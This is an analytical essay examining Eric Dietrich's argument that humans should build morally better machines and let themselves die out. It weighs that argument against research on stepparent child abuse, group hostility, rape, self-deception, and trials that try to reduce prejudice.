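# Eric Dietrich's argument that evolution left humans with moral defects they cannot remove

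## What Dietrich argues, step by step

Eric Dietrich, a philosopher at Binghamton University in New York State, has argued since 2001 that human beings should build machines morally better than themselves and then let their own species die out. He claims that natural selection built the capacity for lying, child abuse, rape and racism into ordinary human psychology, and that moral teaching will not remove it. A machine without this evolutionary history, he argues, could lack that capacity. His position is an early and rather gloomy version of successionism, the current name for the view that artificial minds should, or may rightly, take humanity's place.

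Dietrich came to the subject partly through engineering. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2017) lists a first degree in mathematics, three years in the artificial intelligence unit of the aerospace company Martin Marietta, and his role as founding editor of the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*. At Binghamton he also taught a course called "The Evolution of Immorality" with two biologists, Anne Clark and David Wilson. Wilson is a well-known defender of group selection, the idea that natural selection acts through the success of whole groups as well as individuals. Group selection also appears in Dietrich's account of racism.

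Three short texts set out the argument. The earliest, "Homo sapiens 2.0: Why we should build the better robots of our nature", is a six-page editorial that Dietrich wrote for his own journal in 2001. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, gives its gist. As programmers learn to mimic the human mind, they need only leave out the nasty tendencies that evolution supplied and put in those that "tend to produce the grandeur of humanity". (John Sullins, a philosopher at Sonoma State University, had Dietrich on his doctoral committee.)

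The second text, *After The Humans Are Gone*, grew out of a 2006 conference keynote and appeared in the magazine *Philosophy Now* in 2007. In it, Dietrich argues from two examples, child abuse and rape. In the manuscript, but not in the magazine version, he refers readers to the 2001 article for a deeper analysis that includes sexism and racism. He gave the fullest statement of his argument in 2011 in *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a chapter in *Machine Ethics*, edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. There he brings racism back in and, unlike in 2007, explains why humans have a duty to improve.

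### The premises

Put together mainly from the 2011 chapter, the argument runs like this:

1. Humans have a duty to become more moral than they are. (Moral.)
2. Humans are "morally bounded": there is a level of morality beyond which they are unlikely to grow, because some of their worst behaviour comes from evolved psychology. (Empirical.)
3. Human-level intelligence is worth keeping, along with the art and science that come of it. (Moral.)
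4. People can build machines that keep these things and lack the evolved defects. (Empirical, though "defects" is a moral word.)
5. So people ought to build the machines. (Moral conclusion.)
6. Once the machines exist, humanity ought to let itself go extinct. (Moral conclusion.)

Dietrich's claims that the facts "entail" this result and that it is "forced upon us" are too strong. The second premise combines two claims, that the behaviour evolved and that nobody can do much about it, and the first could be true without the second. Short sight, for example, runs in families, but glasses correct it. Someone could accept everything Dietrich believes about human ancestry and still think that laws, schools or a different upbringing will correct the behaviour. The step from 5 to 6 also has a gap, discussed below.

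### The Copernican turn

The first premise starts from the familiar idea that people get better at being moral. A child who enjoys pulling the wings off flies may grow into an adult who sees that this is cruel. People in countries that once openly embraced slavery come to think it wrong.

In Dietrich's model, the child first learns that others are genuine beings like oneself, with fears, hopes and desires, who can feel pain and joy. The harder step is to conclude that others matter too, because they are like oneself and one matters oneself. Dietrich calls this step the Copernican turn. Copernicus argued in 1543 that the Earth was not the centre of the universe, and the child similarly learns that they are not the centre.

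The turn comes in degrees, and people are more moral the further they have taken it. Dietrich thinks it requires sympathy as well as intellect, which puts him closer to Hume than to Kant, to whom he attributes the view that intellect alone is enough. He also thinks the turn motivates people, because someone who sees that other beings matter takes on duties towards them and comes to care about their flourishing. Whole societies change slowly, as many individuals make the turn and social pressure then influences each of them. Dietrich writes that only 150 years ago whole societies thought slavery perfectly decent, and that people still practise it widely although every nation has outlawed it.

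Dietrich gives a separate, brief argument that humans have a duty to improve morally. Humans still do horrible things every day to one another and to other animals. Calling an act horrible means that nobody should do it. Humans can stop only by rising above their present level of morality, so they ought to do so.

Unlike morality, mathematics carries no duty to improve. People have got better at it over the millennia, to great benefit, but they have no moral or mathematical obligation to continue. A civilisation that stopped at long division would have missed a great deal, but it would not have wronged anyone. Dietrich thinks the same of music, art, sport and exploration. Where improvement does seem to be a duty, as in medicine or government, he attributes the duty to a moral component of the activity.

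This is an easy moral premise to accept, but the duty it establishes is to do less harm. Dietrich describes the aim as coming to harm "as few other living things as possible".

### What the evolutionary thesis covers

Dietrich's evolutionary thesis is that ordinary bad behaviour comes from evolved psychology. By "ordinary" he means statistically common, or, as he put it in 2007, within "the bump of the bell curve". He lists lying, cheating, stealing, rape, murder, assault, mugging, child abuse, and discrimination by sex, race, religion, sexual preference and national origin.

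Lying clearly belongs under the bump, but the act of murder doesn't, because most people never kill anyone. Dietrich partly acknowledges this problem. In 2011 he concedes that not everybody has raped or murdered, adds that many have thought about it, and says that the real issue is the *capacity* for being bad, which he calls "an intrinsic part of our humanity". This keeps such crimes on the list but weakens the argument. A capacity is much harder to measure than a crime, and a low murder rate is no evidence that people lack the capacity for murder. But the duty in the first premise concerns harm, and how much harm people do depends on how often they act on the capacity. Dietrich would therefore have a much weaker case for replacing the members of a society in which everyone could kill but hardly anyone did.

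Dietrich excludes Hitler, Pol Pot, the Oklahoma City bomber Timothy McVeigh, the Columbine murderers and the September 11 terrorists from his thesis, "at least here", although he suspects that evolution would help to explain them too. He says that science has no good account of such people beyond vague talk of broken minds and rare circumstances. The exclusion is in tension with the end of the same chapter, where he names our evolutionary heritage as the cause of battlefields. Wars need leaders as well as ordinary soldiers, and he doesn't explain how to divide the blame.

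Dietrich also argues that humans are "hardwired to be moral" as well as immoral, and that this is a big part of why they behave as well as they do. He adds that their large brains let some of them see how to extend morality further. He considers human immorality as natural as human morality, but he doesn't claim that people are wholly bad.

Under the long list lie three preferences, each of which he says evolution gave us because it helped the species to continue:

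- **Kin.** Males of many mammal species kill or neglect infants that are unlikely to be their own, and Dietrich reads the abuse of stepchildren as the human version.
- **One's own group.** Group selection favours cooperation inside the group and, where groups compete, hostility between them. Which group a person dislikes is historical accident, on this view, but the tendency to dislike some group is genetic.
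- **Mating.** Dietrich takes rape to be either an adaptation, a trait that selection favoured because of what it does, or a by-product, a trait that selection did not favour in itself but that comes along with one it did. Either way, he says, it is part of the human blueprint.

Other species have the same preferences. Humans are the only ones, he adds, who also know that some ways of satisfying them are wrong.

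The examples cover much less than the list does. In 2007 and 2011 Dietrich names assault and murder but gives no separate account of aggression, which appears only as fighting between groups and in the killing of infants. Both texts list sex discrimination without explaining it. Lying, cheating, stealing and murder get a single conditional sentence in 2011: if we add that people do these things too because they are human, then humanity is the source of much suffering. Neither text mentions self-deception, which is a little surprising, because it would have helped his argument, since people can hardly correct a fault that they hide from themselves.

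### How strong is "cannot be fixed"?

Not as strong as a summary of Dietrich's position tends to make it sound. His wording shifts, sometimes within a page.

Dietrich's definition of being morally bounded includes a threshold beyond which humans are "unlikely to grow". He rates the chance that they will ever become fully moral, or even very moral, as "Not good", and calls the idea that they could improve significantly on their present attitudes and behaviour "extremely dubious". These are all judgements of probability, but in the bluntest line of the 2011 chapter he goes further and says that education and a correct upbringing "don't work". He calls this pretty obvious and does not argue for it.

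The 2007 version is more careful and more interesting. Dietrich writes that if the evolutionary theories are right, teaching either will not work "or will require draconian social measures". He thereby concedes that a harsh enough society might succeed. The reason to reject such measures is then their harshness, and whether they are too harsh is a moral question that no evolutionary theory can settle. He even tells those who believe in education to try it, since they have nothing to lose, though he expects them to fail.

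So the claim to test is that humans are very unlikely to become much more moral without unacceptable sacrifices. This is weaker than claiming that they cannot become more moral. If they could not, it would be odd to say, as the first premise does, that they have a duty to.

The weaker reading has two consequences. First, it puts the limit on moral progress close to where people already are, since Dietrich doubts that there is much more to come. This is hard to reconcile with his own account of slavery and discrimination, which describes large changes within a few generations, while human genes barely changed. Someone applying the same reasoning in 1800 might well have called the abolition of slavery extremely dubious. Second, the argument now depends on a comparison. Education's poor chance of success counts in favour of machines only if machines have a better chance, and in 2011 Dietrich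 still thought human-level AI was many decades away, if not centuries.

### Keeping the art and leaving the stage

Dietrich wants his machines, which he names Homo sapiens 2.0, to carry forward what is good in humanity. In 2007 he proposes giving them our best moral theories, but in 2011 he relies on sympathy. He spends nearly half of the 2007 essay on an objection to the idea that the machines would keep art and science going. He calls this objection Weinberg's Problem, after the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more pointless it seems.

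To stop the machines from drawing hateful distinctions based on religion or tribe, their builders would give them a purely scientific picture of the world. The machines would never have believed that the sun was a god or that thunder was a hammer. Because they had been handed their world-view, they would feel no awe, and without awe they would produce no art and no profound science. They would "while away their lives being good", and Dietrich grants that this hardly seems worth giving up a species for.

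Dietrich answers that humans will face the same trouble as their science advances, and that philosophy will save the machines from it. Consciousness, free will and the basis of morality will puzzle them as they puzzle us, and puzzlement can turn into wonder. This answer is more convincing for science than for art. A machine stuck on the problem of consciousness might well take up philosophy, but it is unclear why it would take up painting. Dietrich himself remarked in 2011 that humans may not care much for the machines' art. If so, the machines may not have preserved what was worth keeping.

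Even if humanity has built better beings, the argument must still explain why humans should then go extinct. Building them does not make any human more moral, so it does not fulfil the duty in the first premise, read literally. Read as a duty to reduce harm, the premise favours extinction with or without machines, and only the value of art, science and intelligence makes the machines necessary. Dietrich's own reason is that these good things used to justify humanity's existence and that, with machines to carry them on, our staying would be "at best pointless and at worst detrimental".

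This treats people as valuable for what they produce, which fits badly with the Copernican turn, according to which the hopes and joys of others matter because they are beings like oneself. Dietrich infers from the machines' moral superiority that they wouldn't kill us, so he seems to think that human lives would matter to them. He never says what the exit involves, though much depends on it. If a generation chose to have no children, far fewer people would be wronged, perhaps none, than if it died by violence. He does point out that about 99 percent of species have already gone extinct naturally and that ours eventually will too, probably without leaving a replacement. That is a reason to want successors, but not to hurry our exit.

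The 2007 essay also gives a separate argument for extinction that doesn't depend on a theory of human psychology. Dietrich cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's 2002 estimate that half of all species will be gone in a hundred years if humans keep destroying the biosphere at the current rate. He concludes that "humans are asteroids" and says one can make a moral case for humanity ending itself soon. This argument depends only on the harm, whatever its cause, so cleaner technology would answer it as well as making people morally better would.

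Successionism predates Dietrich. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that humanity might eventually produce "a worthy successor". He was impressed that intelligent machines would escape the slow pace of human learning and the even slower pace of biological evolution. Such machines could be worthy successors even if people had no moral defects. Dietrich's argument, however, requires people to be bad by nature and more or less permanently, and criminologists, biologists and psychologists have evidence about that.

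## Are these behaviours evolved? Crime records, models and experiments

Dietrich's three examples of evolved bad behaviour are child abuse, hostility to other groups, and rape. Research on child abuse relies mostly on crime records. Work on group hostility uses mathematical models and laboratory games, while the argument about rape uses crime surveys and evidence from other animals.

### Child abuse

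Dietrich writes that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed. He takes this from *Homicide* (1988), by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson. They reasoned that selection favoured parents who directed their care towards their own offspring. Stepparents would then, on average, feel less of the love that restrains a tired or angry parent, and would harm children more often. Daly and Wilson later named the higher rate of harm by stepparents the Cinderella effect.

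Daly and Wilson measured the risk to stepchildren by comparing the homes of victims with the homes of children in general. *The "Cinderella effect"* (Daly and Wilson, 2023) describes an American archive of abuse reports that covered about half the country and included 279 deaths from physical abuse in 1976. More than half of those victims were under two, and 43 percent lived with a stepparent. Very few American children of that age did, which put the risk to stepchildren at about 100 times the risk to children living with both genetic parents. For abuse in general, *Child Abuse and Other Risks of Not Living with Both Parents* (Daly and Wilson, 1985) compared a telephone survey of households in Hamilton, Ontario, with records of known victims. Preschoolers with a stepparent were 40 times more likely to become abuse cases.

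These ratios are enormous, but the risk to any one stepchild is small. *An assessment of some proposed exceptions to the phenomenon of nepotistic discrimination* (Daly and Wilson, 2001) reports that in Canada from 1974 to 1990, genetic fathers beat 74 children under five to death and stepfathers beat 55 to death. In an average year, about 1,665,000 children of that age lived with a genetic father and only about 10,000 with a stepfather. The yearly death rate was therefore 2.6 per million children for genetic fathers and 321.6 per million for stepfathers, a ratio of more than 120. But 321.6 per million is only about one child in 3,100 a year, or roughly one in 620 over a child's first five years. A social worker who treated every stepfather as a warning sign would have watched 10,000 children a year to find about three deaths, and would have missed the fatal beatings by genetic fathers, which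 were more than half of the total.

So having a stepfather can be a strong risk factor and still predict very little. It also may not be the strongest risk factor. Temrin (2024), in *Paternal Filicide in Sweden*, examined 174 children under 15 killed by fathers or stepfathers between 1965 and 2009. Children living alone with their biological father faced the highest risk. Among under-fives, their risk was ten times that of children living with two biological parents, while the risk for stepchildren was almost six times as high. Wilson, Daly and a colleague had found the same ranking for child abuse in the United States in 1980, so Dietrich's "best predictor" claim was doubtful well before he made it.

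The size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers count:

| Study | Children and cause of death | Risk from stepfathers compared with genetic fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Daly and Wilson, Canada 1974–1990 | Under 5, beatings | 123 times |
| The same, married fathers only | Under 5, beatings | 40 times |
| The same, unmarried live-in fathers only | Under 5, beatings | 19 times |
| Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson (2018), *Child homicides by stepfathers*, England and Wales 2000–2015 | Under 5, any method | 16 times |
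| The same, live-in fathers only | Under 5, any method | 11 times |
| The same, also adjusted for father's age | Under 5, any method | 6 times |
| The same, live-in fathers only | 5 to 17, any method | No difference |
| Temrin, Sweden 1965–2009 | Under 5, any method | Almost 6 times |

Nobes and colleagues noticed that British police forms could list a mother's boyfriend as a stepfather even if he lived elsewhere, whereas household surveys counted only men living with the child. This mismatch inflates the ratio, though Daly and Wilson say they excluded non-resident boyfriends from their estimates. Stepfathers are also younger on average, and young fathers of both kinds kill more often. The adjusted figure of six comes from only 11 killings by stepfathers, and its margin of error runs from about three to twelve. Daly replied in *"Cinderella Effects" in Lethal Child Abuse Are Genuine and Large*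 (2022) that fatal beatings do show effects of 100-fold or more in several countries. The two sides are partly discussing different things, since beatings are the category with the largest gap.

Temrin and colleagues reported in 2000 that Swedish stepchildren faced no extra risk. Daly and Wilson showed that they had compared victims, who were mostly very young, with all children up to 15, who had had far longer to acquire a stepparent. After correction, stepchildren aged one to four faced about eight times the risk of other children their age. Temrin's longer study has since found extra risk too, so hardly anyone in this dispute still denies that small stepchildren are at greater risk.

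Whether the missing genetic tie causes the excess is harder to settle. Poverty doesn't seem to explain it, since Daly and Wilson found little or no link between poverty and stepfamilies in their North American data. Their best evidence comes from abusive homes with both stepchildren and the abusers' own children. In three studies, the parents abused only the stepchildren in 10 of 10, 9 of 10 and 19 of 22 such homes. This suggests that the abuse wasn't just general violence, since a generally violent man would presumably hit his own children as well.

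Nobes and colleagues propose instead that any father is most dangerous in his first year with a child, before he has formed a bond. That year begins at birth for a genetic father but may begin at any time for a stepfather. This would explain why killings by stepfathers peaked in the child's second year, and why the extra risk vanished among older children, even though they are no more closely related to their stepfathers than toddlers are. The hypothesis is good, but a study of a village in Trinidad, cited by Daly and Perry (2022) in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates*, counts against it. Some men there had moved in with women already pregnant by someone else. These men had lived with the children from birth, yet they were more hostile to the children than other stepfathers were.

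Criminal history complicates both accounts. Among the Swedish child killers whose records Temrin could trace, six out of ten stepfathers and 11 of 63 biological fathers had convictions for violence. In the wider population, though, single fathers and stepfathers had almost identical rates of violent conviction, 7.7 and 7.8 percent, and no single father in the study beat a child to death. The single fathers who killed mostly did so after a separation or during a custody fight, and usually attempted suicide. More than half of the stepfathers who killed did so in a conflict with the child, often to stop it crying. This difference fits Daly and Wilson's theory, although the study includes only 15 children killed by stepfathers.

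The newest large study cannot settle whether these behaviours evolved. Berg, Kuja-Halkola and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality in offspring with parental criminal convictions*, followed 4.2 million children born in Sweden. Of the 251 who died by homicide, 41 percent had a parent with a conviction for violence, compared with 9 percent of all the children. Some of those convictions may be for the killing itself, and the study covers legal parents, not stepfathers. *Physical abuse of children by stepfathers in Colombia*, which examines non-fatal violence, attributes much of the excess abuse by stepfathers to other differences between the families.

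Dietrich's comparison with langurs is weaker than his statistic. Male langurs take over a troop by force and then kill the infants in it. Sarah Hrdy, who studied them in Rajasthan in the 1970s, proposed that the killing benefits the male because a mother without an infant soon becomes fertile again and can bear his young. Later research supported her explanation for langurs, lions and other species. Daly and Perry ask whether it also holds for human stepfathers and answer "Clearly not!" They argue that human killings are extremely rare, invite revenge and are very inefficient, often following weeks or months of non-fatal assaults that only increase the effort needed to raise the child. Daly and Wilson had already written in 2001 that the killing of stepchildren was "certainly not an adaptation" of the langur kind.

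The researchers Dietrich relies on therefore see the violence as a by-product. Selection favoured parents who care most for their own children, and abuse is a rare, maladaptive extreme of that preference. Langurs are also not the only animals that can be compared with humans. In many bird species a new mate helps to feed the previous partner's chicks, because doing so wins or keeps the mate, though replacement male bluebirds feed them less than the chicks' fathers would. Daly and Perry place humans in this middle ground, since most stepparents help, but somewhat less than birth parents do. American households with a stepmother, for example, spend less on children's food and medical check-ups. This milder favouritism fits the description "statistically common" much better than murder does.

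### Hostility between groups

Dietrich names no study for his claim that group selection made people dislike outsiders, and group selection has an old difficulty. Suppose a helpful act reduces the helper's offspring by *c* and brings the group *b* extra offspring, shared equally. Helpers always do worse than selfish members of the same group, but groups with many helpers outgrow groups with few. Let *F* be the share of variation in helpfulness that lies between groups rather than within them. The gain from competition between groups is proportional to (*b* − *c*)*F*, and the loss within groups to *c*(1 − *F*). Helping spreads if the gain exceeds the loss, which simplifies to *bF* > *c*. If groups barely differ in helpfulness, *F* is close to zero and selfishness spreads instead.

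The economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), modelled how hostility could help to overcome this. Some of their simulated people are altruists, who help their group to their own disadvantage. Each person is also either tolerant, and can gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, or parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. Parochial altruists do the fighting. The more parochial members two groups have, the more likely a hostile encounter between them becomes, and the side with more fighters tends to win. The winners' descendants then replace the members the losing group lost.

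Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders survived by itself under the conditions that Choi and Bowles thought realistic for early humans. Altruists who never fought lost out to selfish neighbours, and hostile people who gave nothing to their group lost the benefits of trade without helping to win wars. Together the two traits could spread, which is a more fully worked-out version of Dietrich's account. But the simulations also settled into a second stable pattern, in which most people were tolerant and selfish and wars were rare, so hostility isn't inevitable in the model. The model also can't show that hostility is genetic, because Choi and Bowles assumed genes for it from the start.

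Biologists still argue about group selection. Many point out that *bF* > *c* has the same form as Hamilton's rule for helping relatives, with *F* as the degree of relatedness, and they see group selection as kin selection under another name. Defenders such as Dietrich's colleague David Wilson think that the group-level description identifies a real cause. This dispute matters less to Dietrich's argument than the size of *F*. Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath (2009), comparing neighbouring nations, estimated *F* at about 0.005 for genes and 0.08 for cultural values. The benefit of an act must therefore be about 200 times its cost under the genetic figure and about 12 times under the cultural one. Bowles's genetic estimates for small foraging groups are much higher, so these results don't rule out his model. But competition between groups may have acted largely on customs,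 in which case people could have learned much of the hostility that Dietrich attributes to genes.

Laboratory experiments can at least show how little it takes to make people favour a group. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel had schoolboys near Bristol, aged 14 and 15, estimate how many dots they saw or choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. He then assigned each boy to a group at random, but told him the assignment was based on his answers. Each boy divided points, worth small sums of money, between two others whom he knew only by code number and group, and could give none to himself.

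The boys favoured their own group, although it had no history and its members never met as a group. Some choices made them trade their group's total gain against its lead over the other group. One scale ran from 7 points for a member of their own group and 1 for a member of the other, up to 19 and 25 respectively. The boys leaned towards the lower end, accepting less for their own group to keep it ahead. This looks rather spiteful, and it is the best support for Dietrich in these experiments.

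Later experiments mostly suggest that people want to help insiders rather than harm outsiders. When Amélie Mummendey and colleagues asked people to hand out unpleasant noise instead of money, the bias towards their own group largely disappeared. Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) let players pay to help their own group, either with or without harming another group. Players overwhelmingly chose the option that did not harm the other group.

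Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu reached a similar result in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), which pools studies of cooperative games. People cooperated more with insiders than with outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen insider would get better treatment than a randomly chosen outsider about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. People treated insiders better than strangers of no stated group, but they treated outsiders no worse than those strangers. The bias was also stronger in games where players depended on one another (0.42) than in games where one player simply gave money away (0.19), so part of it seems to come from expecting insiders to return the favour.

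Dietrich's moral worry still stands, because an employer who hires only from their own group discriminates against everyone else, even without hating anybody, and discrimination is on his list. But the games do not support his claim that people tend by nature to hate or dislike outsiders. Volunteers playing for small sums are very different from rival militias, though, and hostility may need threat or competition to bring it out. Dietrich himself says that group selection produces animosity "where groups overtly compete", but a few lines later he drops that condition and describes the dislike as simply genetic.

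### Rape

Dietrich's discussion of rape relies on *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), by the biologist Randy Thornhill and the anthropologist Craig Palmer. They argue against the view that rape is about power and not sex. Their evidence includes the facts that most victims are young, that rape occurs across cultures, and that males of some other species force females to mate. Male scorpionflies have a clamp on the abdomen that seems specialised for holding an unwilling female. Men have no such organ, so an adaptation for rape would have to be psychological. Thornhill favoured the hypothesis that men have such an adaptation, while Palmer thought that rape was a by-product of other evolved traits, such as men's readiness for sex without commitment.

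Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry criticised the book in their *Nature* review, *Rape as an Adaptation* (2000). They cited an American survey in which 29 percent of victims were under 11, an age group that made up only about 15 percent of the female population. Children that young cannot conceive, so selection for reproduction does not directly explain these crimes. The age of offenders, which Dietrich also cites, is weak evidence because young men also commit a large share of robberies and assaults. Coyne and Berry also objected that a by-product account could fit almost any human behaviour.

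In *Controversies in the Evolutionary Social Sciences* (2001), Eric Alden Smith, Monique Borgerhoff Mulder and Kim Hill tried to estimate whether rape would have increased a man's reproductive success. They considered a 25-year-old man among the Ache, a people of Paraguay who lived by foraging. They estimated a chance of about 15 percent that a victim was of fertile age and condition, and a 7 percent chance that she would then conceive. They put the chance that the pregnancy would last at 90 percent, and the chance that the mother would raise the child at 90 percent. Multiplying these gives 0.0085, or less than one surviving child per hundred rapes. They weighed this against the risk that the victim's relatives would kill the man and that others would stop helping him and his children. The expected loss of reproductive success was about ten times the expected gain.

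This is a rough calculation for one society, but its margin is wide, and it counts heavily against the idea that a general tendency to rape is an adaptation. A narrower tendency, active only where men ran little risk of punishment, as in some wars, could still be one. That claim would need separate evidence, which the ages of victims do not provide.

Whether rape is an adaptation or a by-product matters to Dietrich's argument because he claims more than that evolution had something to do with it. If selection had favoured rape itself, men would carry a mechanism that produces it under the right conditions. If rape is a by-product, selection favoured only the traits that contribute to it, and circumstances may determine whether those traits ever lead to rape. Reading is a by-product of eyes and a capacity for language that evolved for other reasons, and for most of human history nobody read.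 Men could likewise keep every evolved desire they have and live in a society with very little rape. Dietrich calls rape part of the human blueprint, but finding out whether societies can achieve this requires evidence about interventions and historical change.

### Self-deception

Other evolutionary thinkers would add self-deception to Dietrich's list. William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, in *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), argue that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars who believe their own lies don't look nervous or have to keep two versions of events straight, and other people may punish an honest mistake less severely. Critics doubt that people were ever good enough at detecting lies for self-deception to evolve this way, since people in experiments correctly tell lies from truths only about 54 percent of the time.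 Von Hippel and Trivers reply that those experiments mostly involve strangers who have little at stake and cannot question one another. Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele (2019) later found that people who knew they would have to persuade others of their ability became more overconfident, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. So self-deception can help people persuade others, but it is still a conjecture that it evolved for this purpose, because people also flatter themselves just to feel better.

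### From behaviour to origins

Crime records are good for testing predictions about who harms whom, and Daly and Wilson deserve credit for testing one that nobody had checked before. But fathers do not end up in stepfamilies at random, so records can't isolate the effect of the missing genetic tie. Adoption comes closer to a natural test. Temrin notes that researchers have found reduced care among stepparents but not among adoptive parents, who are also unrelated to the children they raise. This suggests that wanting the child matters a great deal, although adoption agencies also screen out many risky parents.

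Animal comparisons are most useful when they come with a test of whether the behaviour is an adaptation. Hrdy had evidence about the timing of langur attacks and what the killer gained from them, and Daly and Perry rejected the human parallel because it failed on those two points. For rape, Dietrich only lists species in which males do something similar, and such a list doesn't show common descent or a common function.

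Models like Choi and Bowles's show that a trait could have evolved under stated conditions. To show that it did, researchers also need evidence that those conditions held and that people inherited the trait through genes rather than upbringing. Experiments such as Tajfel's identify what triggers a behaviour in people who have already spent years learning from a culture. A bias that appeared early in childhood in very different societies would be better evidence of an evolved origin, but it would not show how far later experience could change the bias.

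## Can evolved behaviour be changed? Intervention trials and historical trends

In 2011, Dietrich rejected the usual view that bad behaviour comes from selfishness, pride and egotism, which people could learn to overcome. He argued that education and upbringing don't work, and that if selfishness is inherent, "then evolution is implicated". He cites no trial of any programme. Of the chapter's four references, only one is about children, a 1992 study of how they develop concern for others. In the footnote that cites it, Dietrich lists the child's environment among the things that researchers on moral development study.

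Yet Dietrich also accepts in the chapter that people and societies improve morally, writing that "Clearly learning is involved". He adds that societies that once only exploited nature now partly defend it. If people learn to be more moral, upbringing almost certainly has some effect. His idea of a moral threshold reconciles the two claims, because learning could bring people up to that threshold but not much beyond it.

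Evidence could reveal such a ceiling. If it existed, progress would slow even though people kept working at it, and societies with very different histories would stall at about the same level. The same programme would also achieve less in places that had already improved. One failed programme would not establish a ceiling, because it might just be a bad programme.

### Evolved does not mean fixed

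Evolution's role in a behaviour does not imply that people can't change it. The same genes can produce different traits in different environments. Some water fleas, for example, grow a pointed helmet if they develop in water that carries chemical traces of predators, while genetically identical fleas in clean water stay round-headed. Natural selection favoured the helmet, yet a pond without predators may contain hardly any helmeted fleas. Other evolved traits, such as having two eyes, barely vary, so researchers have to find out case by case how much a trait depends on conditions.

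Racism is a good test case because psychologists used to think people could not help sorting strangers by race. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, doubted that evolution had produced a special sense for race. Our ancestors travelled on foot and would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race, but they did need to know who was allied with whom. The mind may therefore track alliances, and use skin colour only where it predicts them.

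To test this, they showed people photographs of eight young men, each paired with lines from an argument between two rival basketball teams. Each team had two black and two white players. The participants watched the argument for less than four minutes and then had to remember who had said what. People tend to mix up people they have put in the same category, so someone who kept confusing one white man with another had probably sorted them by race. When all eight men dressed alike, sorting by race was strong (0.67 on a scale from 0, no sorting, to 1, the maximum) and sorting by team was weak (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49.

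The effect has been replicated, but it is smaller than it first appeared. In *Can race really be erased?*, Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014) repeated the experiment online with 463 Americans. Adding the shirts again reduced sorting by race, but the correlation between the two was only 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original experiments. In *A Meta-Analysis of the "Erasing Race" Effect in the United States*, Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020) pooled nine such results and found a correlation of 0.137.

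The original design also had a flaw that nobody noticed for nearly twenty years. Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a byproduct*, pointed out that both versions of the experiment had mixed-race teams, so comparing them showed only the effect of coloured shirts. He reran it with 396 students and added a version in which the same men wore the same shirts but did not belong to teams. Sorting by race was 0.75 without teams, and 0.53 or 0.49 with them, depending on the sport. Sorting by race disappeared in one further version, but the students could match shirts to statements during that memory test, which probably exaggerated the fall. Sorting by sex changed much less. The original hypothesis therefore survived a better test than the first experiment. Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014), in *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the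 Color of Our Skin*, had already found a similar pattern with charity workers, so the effect doesn't require the groups to be in a quarrel.

The participants kept sorting people but switched from race to teams, and sorting people by race is not the same as mistreating them. Dietrich could accept all of this, since he already thinks that history determines which groups a person dislikes. But he lists racial discrimination among the evolved evils, and this evidence suggests that people could keep their evolved interest in alliances while race came to matter much less to them. It is harder to say whether anyone can bring this about outside a laboratory.

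### What trials have achieved

Most programmes to reduce prejudice work a little. *Prejudice Reduction* (Paluck, Porat and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 418 randomised experiments from 2007 to 2019 and found an average effect of 0.36 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), that would move an American who rated black people at 40 up to about 48. The average was 0.61 in the smallest fifth of the experiments but only 0.19 in the largest fifth, which would move the same person to 44. This suggests that researchers publish small studies mainly when they get impressive results.

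Dietrich's claim is about education, and the review includes 20 experiments on moral, multicultural and anti-bias education. Their average effect was 0.30, or 0.23 in the five largest. For diversity training, the two largest experiments averaged only 0.07. Saying that such programmes "don't work" is too strong for education but close to accurate for diversity training. However, 76 percent of all the experiments in the review tested what the reviewers call light-touch interventions, which are cheap and usually take less than ten minutes. Interventions this short can't be expected to show the limits of human nature.

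Long-run opinion data suggest that much larger changes are possible. Between 1984 and 2016, Americans' average rating of gay people on the same kind of scale rose from 31 to 61. Paluck and colleagues put this at 1.09 standard deviations, or almost six times the effect in the largest experiments. These data are observational, so it is difficult to say what caused the change, but the period was too short for much genetic change in the American population.

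More demanding trials bring hostile groups together. Mousa, in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), worked with Christian footballers who had fled the Islamic State in 2014, many of whom believed their Muslim neighbours had helped the attackers. She recruited 42 amateur teams for two-month leagues and randomly assigned each team either three extra Muslim players or three extra Christian players. Players with Muslim teammates were 13 percentage points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season and 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. Six months after the league ended, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week.

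These effects are large for about as hard a setting as one could choose, but they hardly reached beyond football. Mousa gave every player a voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, and players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use it. They also did not blame Muslim civilians less for what Christians had suffered, though they agreed more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary.

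In a Nigerian trial, behaviour also changed more than belief. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, studied 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a city with a history of religious riots. After sixteen weeks of computer training, men from mixed classes were as prejudiced as before but discriminated less than men from single-religion classes. Part of this difference arose because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination. The difference in behaviour matters more to Dietrich's argument than the unchanged attitudes, because he starts from a moral duty to do less harm.

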